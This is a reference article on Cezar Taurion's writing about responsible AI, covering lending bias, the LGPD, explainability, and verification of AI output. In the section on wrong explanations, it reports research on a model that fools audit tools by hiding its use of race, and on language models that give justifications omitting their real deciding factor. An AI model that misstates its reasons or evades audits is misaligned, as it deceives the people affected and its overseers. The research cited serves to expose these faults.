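# Cezar Taurion on AI ethics, bias and responsible AI in companies

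## Who Cezar Taurion is and what he writes about AI

Cezar Taurion is a Brazilian information technology consultant and columnist who writes about artificial intelligence for the executives and software developers who buy, build and run it in companies. He often writes about the difference between an impressive demonstration and a system that a business can depend on. This brings his work close to the field called AI ethics or responsible AI, which covers whether automated systems treat people fairly, whether anyone can explain their results, what happens to personal data, and who is responsible when a system fails. Taurion approaches these questions as an engineer and a management adviser.

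### Career and outlets

iMasters, a Brazilian site for software developers, prints a short biography beside each of his essays. The one that accompanied iMasters' *Os agentes de IA podem se tornar a futura dívida técnica* (2026) on 21 July 2026 lists him as chief executive of Litteris Consulting. He has worked in information technology, and studied it, since the late 1970s. His education combines economics, a master's degree in computer science and an MBA in services marketing. He speaks at industry conferences, has written for CIO Magazine and Mundo Java, and is the author of seven books. Their subjects include free software, grid computing (many machines sharing one large task), embedded software (the programs inside cars and appliances), cloud computing and big data.

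The biography mentions his experience at global companies but doesn't name them. It is undated and may be some years old, since its list of book subjects ends with big data, a theme of the early 2010s. His title may therefore be out of date, although iMasters still listed it in July 2026.

### The concepts behind the debate

A machine-learning system derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not. Developers use them to train a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers. The model predicts the outcome of each loan, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula fits the old loans well, and the bank applies it to new customers. The procedure does not check whether the bank's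 past decisions were fair. Developers first train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way on text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the procedure corrects it.

An automated system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways its purpose does not justify. A lending model is meant to distinguish between applicants, so turning down those with heavy debts is not bias. But if it gives everyone from a certain district a lower score because the bank's staff did so for twenty years, it has learned a prejudice from the records. Deleting the column for race or sex rarely fixes this, because an address or a school can stand in for it. Computação Brasil (2020), the magazine of the Brazilian Computer Society, attributed the problem to social biases that the mass of training data may contain, and reported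 researchers' warnings that intelligent systems can make those biases worse.

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular result. A large model may have billions of adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds on its own to a reason such as "income too low", so even its developers may be unable to say why it refused an applicant. The explanation needed also depends on who wants it. An applicant needs to know what to change or contest, while an auditor needs to know how the system behaves across thousands of cases.

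AI governance means the rules, roles and checks that determine how an organisation chooses, uses and supervises AI. In *IA em uso, governança em pauta*, a note from a Brazilian law firm, Reis and Guerra (2026) argue that companies will use AI in any case, so what matters is how it enters their decisions and, above all, who answers for the effects. They add that Brazil has no company-law framework specific to AI.

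The LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, Law 13.709 of 2018), Brazil's general data protection law, governs how companies and public bodies may use information about identifiable people. The ANPD, the national data protection authority, enforces it.

### The essays in order of date

Taurion's earliest dated columns on AI in this report come from NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, where he wrote under the heading "Mente Programada" (programmed mind). NeoFeed's *deep learning* page lists two of them, from September and November 2019. Everything else comes from iMasters in mid-2026. The site's count of his articles was 229 on 12 June, the date of iMasters' *A IA está acelerando o desenvolvimento ou a dívida técnica?* (2026), and 246 on 21 July. He had added 17 articles in under six weeks, more than his yearly average since joining the site in 2010.

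Four of Taurion's 2026 essays bear most directly on responsible use, three of them published by iMasters. *A próxima crise da IA pode ser a falta de verificadores* concerns the shortage of people able to check what AI produces, and *Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia e vira infraestrutura estratégica* concerns Brazil's dependence on foreign suppliers. *A IA deixou de ser um problema de modelos* covers the software and controls that must surround a model before a company can trust it with real work. The fourth essay, dated 21 July, is about agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and what happens when a company accumulates too many of them.

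*Se a IA exige uma revolução organizacional* and *Aprender IA virou diferencial. Acreditar no hype não é obrigatório*, both published by iMasters in 2026, appear from their titles to be part of an ongoing argument against the industry's sales talk.

Some titles in the chronology below use trade terms. Technical debt is the extra work that programmers' shortcuts create later. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a method in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to data and tools. Tokens are the fragments of text that suppliers usually count to bill for a model's use.

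| Date | Outlet | Title, some shortened | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Sept 2019 | NeoFeed | Como deixar as máquinas mais inteligentes | How to make machines more intelligent |
| 21 Nov 2019 | NeoFeed | O potencial (e as limitações) da inteligência artificial | The potential (and limitations) of AI |
| 29 May 2026 | iMasters | IA em Engenharia de Software | AI in software engineering |
| 5 June 2026 | iMasters | O próximo desafio da IA não é gerar código | AI's next challenge is knowing whom to trust |
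| 9 June 2026 | iMasters | O problema oculto dos projetos de RAG | The hidden problem of RAG projects |
| 11 June 2026 | iMasters | O problema não é gastar pouco com IA | The problem is spending a lot without creating value |
| 12 June 2026 | iMasters | A IA está acelerando o desenvolvimento ou a dívida técnica? | Is AI speeding up development or technical debt? |
| 16 June 2026 | iMasters | IA não está eliminando profissões | AI is transforming work, not eliminating professions |
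| 19 June 2026 | iMasters | A próxima crise da IA pode ser a falta de verificadores | AI's next crisis may be a lack of verifiers |
| 22 June 2026 | iMasters | Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia | When AI becomes strategic infrastructure |
| 26 June 2026 | iMasters | Se a IA exige uma revolução organizacional | If AI demands an organisational revolution, why have the big technology companies not had theirs? |
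| 2 July 2026 | iMasters | Aprender IA virou diferencial | Learning AI is an advantage; believing the hype is optional |
| 9 July 2026 | iMasters | LLMs não entendem confidencialidade | LLMs do not understand confidentiality; your architecture must |
| 10 July 2026 | iMasters | IA cria conhecimento? | Does AI create knowledge? |
| 13 July 2026 | iMasters | O novo paper da Anthropic | Anthropic's new paper does not prove that LLMs think |
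| 15 July 2026 | iMasters | A IA deixou de ser um problema de modelos | AI is now a software engineering problem |
| 16 July 2026 | iMasters | MCP não é apenas integração | MCP is a new risk surface for corporate AI |
| 17 July 2026 | iMasters | A ilusão dos tokens baratos | The illusion of cheap tokens |
| 20 July 2026 | iMasters | O maior truque dos LLMs | The LLMs' greatest trick: turning linear algebra into language |
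| 21 July 2026 | iMasters | Os agentes de IA podem se tornar a futura dívida técnica | AI agents may become the company's future technical debt |

To judge by the counter, he published four more essays between 12 June and 21 July.

### Opinion and advice from inside the market

These are short opinion pieces for managers, and Taurion earns his living in the market he describes. His 21 July essay, for example, opens with a recent working meeting with the chief technology officer of an unnamed large company. He presents his main recommendation, to invest in a common platform for agents, as the conclusion of that conversation. The advice may be sound, but companies hire consultants for this kind of project.

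Taurion compares AI agents to earlier waves of software. A company adopted one system to solve a problem, and a second soon followed. The company then added small customisations, connections to older systems, exceptions and business rules. Some years later, few people could explain how it all worked, and fear of changing it slowed the company down. He sees "strong signs" that part of this cycle will repeat with agents, but faster, because simple tools now let almost any department build one in a few hours without going through the central IT team.

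Taurion does not list the signs, and his iMasters essay includes no survey, count of failed projects or company that a reader could look up. The mechanism he describes is still plausible. He says that complexity tends to grow faster than the number of agents because they share data and depend on one another. In the extreme case, where every agent can call every other, ten agents have 45 possible connections and a hundred have 4,950. Few companies would connect all their agents this way, so the actual growth depends on design, which is the point of his advice. Managers can reasonably treat the essay as a practitioner's warning, but they can't use it to estimate how often the trouble occurs or what it costs.

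He is more open about uncertainty in the essay of 15 July, which adopts the English phrase "Production Agent Harness" for the infrastructure that makes an agent safe, observable and open to audit. He concedes that the term has not settled yet and says only that such an architecture will probably become common. His argument starts from the point that a chatbot's wrong answer usually leaves a user with a bad experience, while an agent that can approve a transaction, send an email or consult confidential records may cause a financial, regulatory or security incident.

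In both July essays, Taurion notes that an agent's behaviour can change while its code stays the same, because the supplier has updated the model or because the documents it draws on have changed. He concludes that testing before launch is not enough and that companies must monitor continuously. He is concerned with quality, cost and security, but the same reasoning would apply to tests for algorithmic bias, since a system that passes in March could fail in September.

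Taurion's vocabulary can mislead readers of the ethics literature. When he describes a system that has become a black box, he means that a company no longer understands its own software, not that a customer can't find out why a bank refused a loan. The word "vieses" (biases) appears in the iMasters essay of 19 June, where it refers to faults that two AI systems may share when one checks the other. None of the four essays is mainly about unequal treatment of groups, explanations owed to individuals or the LGPD. The title of the 9 July essay comes closest to data protection, but it refers to confidentiality, which covers trade secrets as much as personal data.

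### From deep learning to the systems around it

In September 2019 Taurion introduced business readers to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. He described it as the technique behind self-driving cars, instant translation and Amazon's Echo speaker. Two months later the NeoFeed column covered obstacles to AI. According to its summary, these were no reason to give up on AI, and understanding them would help companies adopt the technology without false expectations.

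By July 2026 Taurion took much of AI's capability for granted. In his iMasters essay of 15 July, he wrote that models still differ in quality, cost and speed, but that for a growing number of business uses the limiting factor is less the model than the engineering needed to use it reliably. His attention has thus moved from what the technology can do to what a company must build around it. His tone has changed less. He warned against false expectations in 2019, and in 2026 he told readers that they need not believe the hype. His writing from late May to late July 2026 shows no clear direction, with technical debt in the title on both 12 June and 21 July.

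Two columns from 2019 are thin evidence for a longer history, and the chronology has no entries between 21 November 2019 and 29 May 2026. Taurion surely published during that time. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, took effect in 2020 and ChatGPT was released in 2022, and both fit his interests. He may have written at length about bias, explainability or personal data in those years, so their absence from his main essays of mid-2026 doesn't show that he considers them unimportant.

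## Automated decisions about people: bias, explanation and personal data

Suppose a lender lets a model decide which credit applications to refuse. A refused applicant may suspect that the model is biased against people from her neighbourhood, and she will want to know why she was refused. An employer that uses a model to sort CVs faces the same questions from its candidates.

### Where prejudice enters the data

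Taurion comes closest to this subject in a column of 21 June 2022, *Quem ensina as máquinas a serem "inteligentes"?* (who teaches machines to be "intelligent"?). According to the summary on NeoFeed, machines do not learn on their own, because people must first do a lot of work to collect, curate and label data. Research for this reference found no essay in which Taurion explains what causes discrimination, discusses a particular incident or unexplained refusals, or sets out what the LGPD requires, though he may well have written one.

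The summary does not mention prejudice, but each task it lists can introduce it, even if the developer never thinks about race or sex. A lender that collects repayment records has them only for people it approved, so it never learns how many of those it refused would have paid. Staff who curate the files may throw out incomplete ones, which may come mostly from people with informal jobs. An employer that labels past recruits as good or bad by whether they were promoted copies its managers' favouritism into the labels.

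In another NeoFeed column, dated 24 August 2022, Taurion offered a basic script for explaining a machine-learning project to chief executives. He thought they should know every stage of the project, and he wanted to secure their support. An executive who knows the stages can also ask who labelled the data and what they counted as success.

Some researchers doubt that more careful data work is enough. Folha de S.Paulo's *Racismo algorítmico é falha estrutural, não técnica, afirmam pesquisadoras* (2026) covers image searches that return photographs of white people, filters that lighten skin, and facial recognition that identifies black people as suspects without evidence. The researchers regard these as consequences of how the technology is structured rather than isolated errors, and one study proposes the name "epistemicídio computacional" (computational epistemicide, the destruction of a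 people's knowledge). A lender can correct a mislabelled file, but if its whole credit history reflects decades of exclusion, relabelling can't produce records of loans that nobody made. The lender then has to ask whether that history should decide new applications at all.

### A worked example: 1,000 applicants

This example uses figures invented for this reference. A lender receives 600 applications from group A and approves 300, or 50%. It receives 400 from group B and approves 120, or 30%. Group B's approval rate is therefore 0.60 times group A's. To raise group B's rate to 50%, the lender would have to approve 200 of its applications, 80 more than it did. To equalize the rates without making more loans, it would have to shift 48 approvals from A to B, which would bring both groups to 42%.

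If both groups had the same underlying approval rate, chance would produce a 20-point gap among a thousand applicants less than once in a million tries. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a ratio of 0.80 as a rough warning threshold in hiring, and the 0.60 here is well below it. The LGPD sets no such threshold. The low ratio is only a reason to investigate, since group B's applicants might have heavier debts.

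Now assume the two groups are equally creditworthy, but for years loan officers approved 50% of applicants from A and 30% from B. The developers notice this and delete the group field but leave the postcode. The lender serves two districts. North has 580 applicants from A and 20 from B, while South has 20 from A and 380 from B. In North the officers approved 290 people from A and 6 from B, or 296 of 600 (49.3%). In South they approved 10 from A and 114 from B, or 124 of 400 (31%).

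A model without the group field learns these two district rates and applies them to everyone in each district. It approves about 292 people from A and 128 from B, so deleting the field moves eight approvals.

The result depends on how closely the districts follow the groups:

| What the model uses | Approved in A (of 600) | Approved in B (of 400) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group field | 300 | 120 | 0.60 |
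| Postcode; North has 580 A and 20 B, South 20 A and 380 B | 292 | 128 | 0.66 |
| Postcode; North has 540 A and 60 B, South 60 A and 340 B | 279 | 141 | 0.76 |
| Postcode; North has 360 A and 240 B, South 240 A and 160 B | 252 | 168 | 1.00 |

The gap disappears only in the last row, where the postcode carries no information about the group. Real application forms also include questions about schools, employers and spending, and a model can combine the answers to predict someone's group more accurately than from the postcode alone.

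Deleting the group field everywhere also prevents a lender from calculating the ratio, and so from noticing the problem. The lender would do better to keep the field in a separate file available to auditors but not to the model. The LGPD classes racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, so the lender needs one of the narrower legal grounds in article 11 to hold it.

### What a test by group uncovered

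A well-documented case from outside Taurion's writing shows why it is useful to measure error rates separately for each group. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. According to Insper's *As máquinas podem ser racistas*, one program misclassified 20% of darker-skinned women and the other two misclassified 34%. None of the three had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

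One manufacturer had claimed an accuracy of 97%. According to Insper, 77% of the people in the data fed into its algorithm were men and 83% were white. MIT's 2018 announcement of the study, however, said the company had used this data to measure the program's accuracy. The difference matters because an unbalanced test set can hide a fault whatever its cause. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of the test photographs and the program failed on 34% of those, the failures would add only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the company could report 97% in good faith.

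After the companies released new versions, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Megvii's from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Amazon, which the original study had left out, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that inferred gender.

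So publicity and a simple breakdown by group led to large improvements within about a year. A lender can break down its own decisions the same way, but its task is harder in one respect because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, while Buolamwini and Gebru could compare each guess with a known answer.

### Which number to watch

Taurion advises companies to keep monitoring AI agents after launch. This advice is hard to apply to credit because the lender must decide what to monitor, and research on fairness has found that sensible measures can conflict.

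Now suppose the two groups in the same thousand applicants are not equally creditworthy, and 300 of the 600 people in A would repay a loan, compared with 120 of the 400 in B. A perfect model would approve exactly those 420 people, and the ratio of approval rates would still be 0.60. To raise group B's approval rate to match group A's 50%, the lender would have to make 80 loans to people who would default.

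An imperfect model raises a further difficulty. Suppose the lender again approves 300 people in A and 120 in B, and 80% of the borrowers in each group repay, which is 240 people in A and 96 in B. The model has then also approved 80% of the people in each group who would have repaid. Both rates are equal across the groups, but the model has approved 60 of the 300 people in A who would default (20%) and only 24 of the 280 in B (8.6%), so people who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan if they are in A.

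Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short formula why this happens. Her subject was risk scores in criminal justice, but the algebra carries over to credit:

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group that would repay, v is the share of approved applicants who do repay, and s is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves. With v and s both at 0.8, the share of non-repayers whom the model approves is 0.5/0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 in group B. If p differs between the groups, a lender that equalises v and s can't also equalise this share, however well the model is engineered, unless everyone it approves repays.

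Some models are still harder to defend than others. In the postcode example, the model approved 49% of good payers in A and 32% in B. The groups were equally creditworthy, so no trade-off required this gap. A company can also choose its measure by asking whom a mistake harms. In lending, a reliable applicant whom the model wrongly refuses loses a loan, so it makes sense to compare approval rates among people who would repay. The lender can estimate these rates by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay, though some of these loans will go bad.

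Even then, people in group B may repay less often because lenders have long charged them higher interest, in which case p itself reflects that discrimination. Taurion's advice to monitor is still sound, but it is incomplete for decisions about people. The lender has to choose a measure and defend that choice, which is partly a moral one, before monitoring can be useful.

### What the LGPD gives a refused applicant

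Suppose a woman from group B who lives in South is refused a loan. The non-discrimination principle in article 6 of the LGPD prohibits processing personal data for "unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes". She has a strong case if she can show that the lender used postcodes in order to exclude her group. Her case is weaker if nobody intended this, because the clause refers to purposes and the lender will reply that its purpose was to predict repayment. She could argue that continuing to use the model is abusive once the lender has seen a ratio of 0.60 and can't justify it. The wording of article 6 allows that argument but doesn't settle it.

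The same article limits a company to the minimum data its purpose requires. She could therefore ask why a decision about a small loan needs the name of her school. Article 11 extends the stricter rules for sensitive data to processing that reveals such data and may cause harm, which could include using a postcode that reveals someone's race.

Article 20 gives her the right to request a review of a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects her interests. This expressly includes decisions that define a person's professional, consumer or credit profile, so a job candidate has the right too. The word "solely" weakens this right, because if a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the lender may claim that a person decided, even if the clerk has never overruled the model.

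The law Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement in December that year. When Congress converted the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, it added a paragraph that would have brought human reviewers back, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph. His stated reasons included damage to start-ups' business models and to the supply of credit. As a result, article 20 does not stop the lender from answering her request with a second automated check.

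In iMasters on 19 June 2026, Taurion warned that two systems with the same biases may validate each other's errors, leaving the risk hidden. He was writing about AI output in general, but the warning also applies here. A second model trained on the same loan officers' records would probably refuse the applicant again, and this review would give the lender more confidence in a bad decision.

She may also request clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, though the lender may withhold trade and industrial secrets. It might tell her that it considers income, debts and place of residence without disclosing how much weight each carries. If it refuses information on these grounds, the ANPD may audit the system for discriminatory aspects. An auditor could, for example, compare approval rates in the North and South without publishing the formula. The law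 permits this audit but doesn't require it, so she can't force the ANPD to act on a complaint.

Credit applicants in Brazil can also ask which personal information went into their credit score and where it came from. The Superior Court of Justice held this in Súmula 550, a 2015 statement of its settled case law, which allows lenders to use a score without the consumer's consent. Asking could be the quickest way for the woman in South to learn that her postcode counted.

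### When the explanation is wrong

A company may answer such a request honestly and still give a false reason. If a simple model adds points for income and subtracts them for debt, anyone with the formula can see why an applicant was refused a loan. For a complex model, developers often use a second program that changes the applicant's details slightly, observes how the result shifts and estimates which details mattered. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that two popular programs of this kind can be deceived. The altered records look slightly unnatural, and the researchers built a model that could recognise them. It decided by race when given real people's records and by a harmless detail when given artificial ones, so the explanations pointed to the harmless detail.

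That required deliberate deceit, but language models can give misleading reasons without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank CVs and explain the ranking, the chatbot may likewise cite "limited experience" when the deciding factor was the candidate's name or address.

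*Transparência versus explicação*, an article on AI in law, argues that an algorithm's decision can be explained without showing its inner workings, just as a person can explain a decision without revealing any neural connections. The explanation has to reformulate matters in a way that makes sense to the people it addresses. The article says the danger for legal argument is too much precision, which would leave lawyers less room to interpret and contest a decision.

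The comparison is partly fair, since a printout of a billion numbers would be no use to the woman in South. But a reason she understands can still be false. If the lender blames her income when her postcode caused the refusal, she may spend a year earning more and be refused again. The lender can test the reason without examining the model's internals by rerunning her application with a higher income and the same address, then with her original income and an address in North. If only the change of address turns the refusal into an approval, the reason it gave her was wrong.

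### What Brazil's AI bill would add

The Senate began work on a broader AI law with a commission of legal experts, which held public hearings in 2022. The Senado Federal's record lists one panel on the risks of bias and discrimination, and another on the same day on transparency, explainability, review, human intervention and the correction of biases. The commission's draft became bill PL 2338/2023. In *Inteligência Artificial e Direitos Fundamentais no Brasil*, Guasque (2025) examines the bill, algorithmic bias and transparency in decisions as questions of fundamental rights.

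The bill as introduced in May 2023 would have given the woman in South several protections she lacks. She would have been told beforehand that she was dealing with an AI system. After the refusal, she could have asked for the main factors in her case, and the lender would have had 15 days to answer, extendable once by another 15. She could also have requested human review, unless the lender proved that this was impossible. The ban on discrimination covered disproportionate effects linked to characteristics such as race and geographic origin, so she would not have had to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. Companies could still have treated people differently if they had a reasonable and legitimate justification, and the lender would no doubt have claimed one.

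The Senate amended the bill, passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version gives people affected by high-risk systems the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. Systems that screen job candidates are on the high-risk list. The 2023 text also listed credit scoring, but lenders and borrowers would need to check whether the current list still includes it and what the Chamber has done with the bill since.

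## Checking what AI produces and answering for it

Much of a company's AI output reaches a colleague before it affects a customer. At a wholesale distributor, for example, developers might use AI to write invoicing software, analysts to forecast demand and lawyers to draft contracts. The company needs people to check this work for mistakes and someone to answer for those that get through.

### Why Taurion expects a shortage of verifiers

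Taurion discusses verification in *A próxima crise da IA pode ser a falta de verificadores* (AI's next crisis may be a lack of verifiers), which iMasters published on 19 June 2026. He argues that AI can produce code, text, analyses and decisions in minutes, but checking them is still slow and expensive and depends on human experience. He writes that productivity without verification is often just volume.

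He uses "verifier" only in the title and doesn't define it, but the rest of the essay suggests he means a specialist with enough experience to judge whether the output is right. At the distributor, a clerk could confirm that a contract contains all the usual clauses, but it would take a verifier to notice that the penalty clause exceeds what Brazilian law allows. In his iMasters essay of 2 July, Taurion describes a similar person as the most valuable professional, someone who has mastered the tools, knows their limits thoroughly and can tell from evidence when a simpler solution would be better.

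He expects a shortage because output grows exponentially while the capacity to audit it grows far more slowly. Companies are also automating the junior tasks through which specialists gain experience. He predicts that more and more organisations will be tempted to use systems before validating them properly.

Some invented figures show how the temptation arises. Two senior developers at the distributor each have 20 hours a week to review software changes. Each change takes an hour, so together they can review 40 a week. With AI, the team's output rises from 40 changes a week to 120. The company can leave 80 waiting, release them unread or cut each review to 20 minutes. Only the first option is safe, but it gives up most of the speed the company paid for.

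Taurion gives no figures for either growth rate, and he doesn't consider that better models may make fewer mistakes. Even if they do, the total number of mistakes may not fall if companies produce more documents. An error rate of 10% in 1,000 documents and a rate of 1% in 10,000 both result in 100 faulty documents. But at the lower rate, a reviewer has to read about 100 documents to find each faulty one, instead of about ten, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

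### What he advises, and what sampling would add

Taurion's June essay offers companies no procedure. In it, he writes that the competitive advantage of the next decade will belong to those who can guarantee reliable results. He is more practical in iMasters on 15 July, where he writes that well-designed systems don't use a language model for everything. They tend to use a business rule or a database query whenever it gives the result faster, more cheaply and more predictably. This also reduces the checking. The distributor can test a tax rule thoroughly once and rely on it until the law changes, whereas a model might handle the next invoice differently. Taurion adds that more sophisticated systems for searching company documents should detect when they lack the evidence for a reliable answer.

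In his iMasters essay of 21 July, Taurion tells companies to monitor the quality of answers continuously, but he doesn't explain how to do this without reading them all. Auditors have long dealt with the same problem by sampling. If the distributor's lawyers check 300 randomly chosen contracts and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the contracts have one. Nearly 50 out of 5,000 contracts could still contain serious errors, so it would make sense for the lawyers to read every large contract in full and sample only the rest.

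### Code that passes its tests

In iMasters on 12 June, a week before the essay on verifiers, Taurion applied a similar argument to software. He warned that AI could produce technical debt on an industrial scale. Technical debt is the later cost of flaws in software, which Yoshida likens to a financial debt in *O uso de técnicas inteligentes para a gestão de dívida técnica*. AI-generated code runs, passes its unit tests (automatic tests of a program's individual parts) and solves the immediate problem, but it may also add complexity that nobody notices until someone has to change the code.

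Suppose the distributor's developers ask an AI tool to add a discount for large orders. The tool copies the tax calculation into the discount code instead of using the existing one. Both versions give the same result, so the tests pass. A year later the tax rate changes. A developer who doesn't know about the copy updates only the original, and every discounted order goes out with the wrong tax.

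Human programmers make this mistake too. Taurion acknowledges that technical debt was already hard to control, but says that people at least in theory understood the implications of their design decisions. He doesn't mention using AI to reduce the debt, for instance by asking it to find and merge duplicated calculations. A developer would still have to check that the merged version was correct, and Taurion's stronger point is that the human capacity to review and understand software hasn't grown along with the capacity to produce it.

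### How well people catch the errors

Some experimental evidence suggests that checking is hard even for trained people. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of them. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice.

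If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 23 points. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. It was also small, and an analyst checking a sales forecast has different habits from a doctor. Still, the result should worry a company that relies on a training course to make its staff reliable reviewers.

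*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, measured how long 16 developers took on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. This reviewing was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

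The tools have improved a great deal since. In February 2026 METR reported on a repeat of the experiment, in which developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. The first result no longer supports a general claim that AI slows good programmers down. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more useful to a manager, because it means staff may be wrong about whether AI saves them time once review is included.

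### Where the next verifiers would learn

Taurion compares the loss of junior work to removing the lower rungs of a ladder and then wondering why there are so few qualified people at the top. There are signs that this loss is under way. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records from the American company ADP to estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In Brazil, Dias (2026), in *O trabalho partido em dois*, draws on a billion job advertisements to describe soaring salaries for some and a generation with no way into work.

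Neither source measures whether companies will run out of experts, which would take years to become visible. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested how using AI affects learning. In the experiment, 52 software developers, most of them junior, worked with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a verifier needs. But participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work, so a company may be able to keep the junior jobs, allow AI and still train people.

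Three days before the essay on verifiers, Taurion published another whose title says AI is transforming work, not eliminating professions. The two positions are compatible because a profession can survive for years on its existing experts while training too few replacements.

### How much of the checking machines can do

The main objection to Taurion is that machines can take over part of the checking. In September 2026 the Israeli computer scientist Yaniv Romano warned of a "verification burden", because AI can produce a complex result in seconds but people may need months or even years to establish that it is correct (Technion, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?*, 2026). A counterexample came from mathematics two months later. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent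 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Although the proof ran to 17 million lines, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

No one could have read 17 million lines in a day. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however hard the proof is to follow. People still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but that is far less work than reading every line.

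Some of the distributor's work is similar. A program can check that an invoice adds up, that a payment matches an order and that every law cited in a contract exists. Developers can even prove that software meets a precise description of what it should do, but they have to write the description first. If they write a tax rate of 17% when the legal rate is 18%, a program that charges every customer the wrong amount will pass the check.

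Now suppose the analysts ask an AI whether to close the warehouse in Recife. A computer can check the arithmetic in the answer. But the managers may disagree on how to weigh lower costs against slower deliveries and lost jobs, and nobody can prove what demand will be in three years, so the computer has no agreed statement to check the recommendation against. An experienced manager can't be certain either, but may notice that the forecast ignores a competitor about to leave the city.

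A company may use a second AI model as a reviewer for questions like this, but Taurion's warning about systems that share the same biases applies here too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, supports that warning with a comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

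The effect on a company's risk can be large. Suppose 100 of the distributor's contracts contain errors and the reviewing model catches 80% of errors in tests. The company expects 20 to remain. If half the errors come from a misreading of the law that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 10 of the others, which leaves 60. The second model has still caught 40 faulty contracts at little cost, so Taurion goes too far when he writes that in such a case the risk doesn't disappear and is only hidden. The danger is that the lawyers will stop checking because they believe only 20 are left.

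### Who answers for an error

Taurion complains that the market celebrates the number of agents, the volume of code and the reduction in staff, while few people discuss who answers when automation fails. His essay of 19 June doesn't answer that question. In his 12 June essay, he says that people inherit the consequences, since the AI won't be woken at three in the morning when a critical service goes down. But the person who suffers the consequences may not be the one at fault. The developer on call may never have seen the code, and the fault may lie with a manager who left no time for a review.

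Articles 932 and 933 of Brazil's Civil Code make an employer liable to outsiders for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The distributor therefore can't escape a claim by pointing out that an employee relied on AI. Some professionals are also personally responsible. Estado de Minas' *Quando a inteligência artificial erra, quem responde é o advogado* (2026) explains that a lawyer who uses AI to prepare a court filing remains responsible for false data, non-existent precedents and failures to check the work.

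In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would repay part of its fee for a government report in Australia worth A$440,000. After the report was published, an outside academic had found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model. A program that looked up each reference could have caught the nonexistent works before publication.

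In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray expects firms that can underwrite the risks of AI output to gain an advantage over those that merely use it. Underwriting a risk means agreeing to bear the loss, as an insurer does. This extends Taurion's idea of guaranteed results, because a firm that promises to pay for errors has a reason to find out how often they occur.

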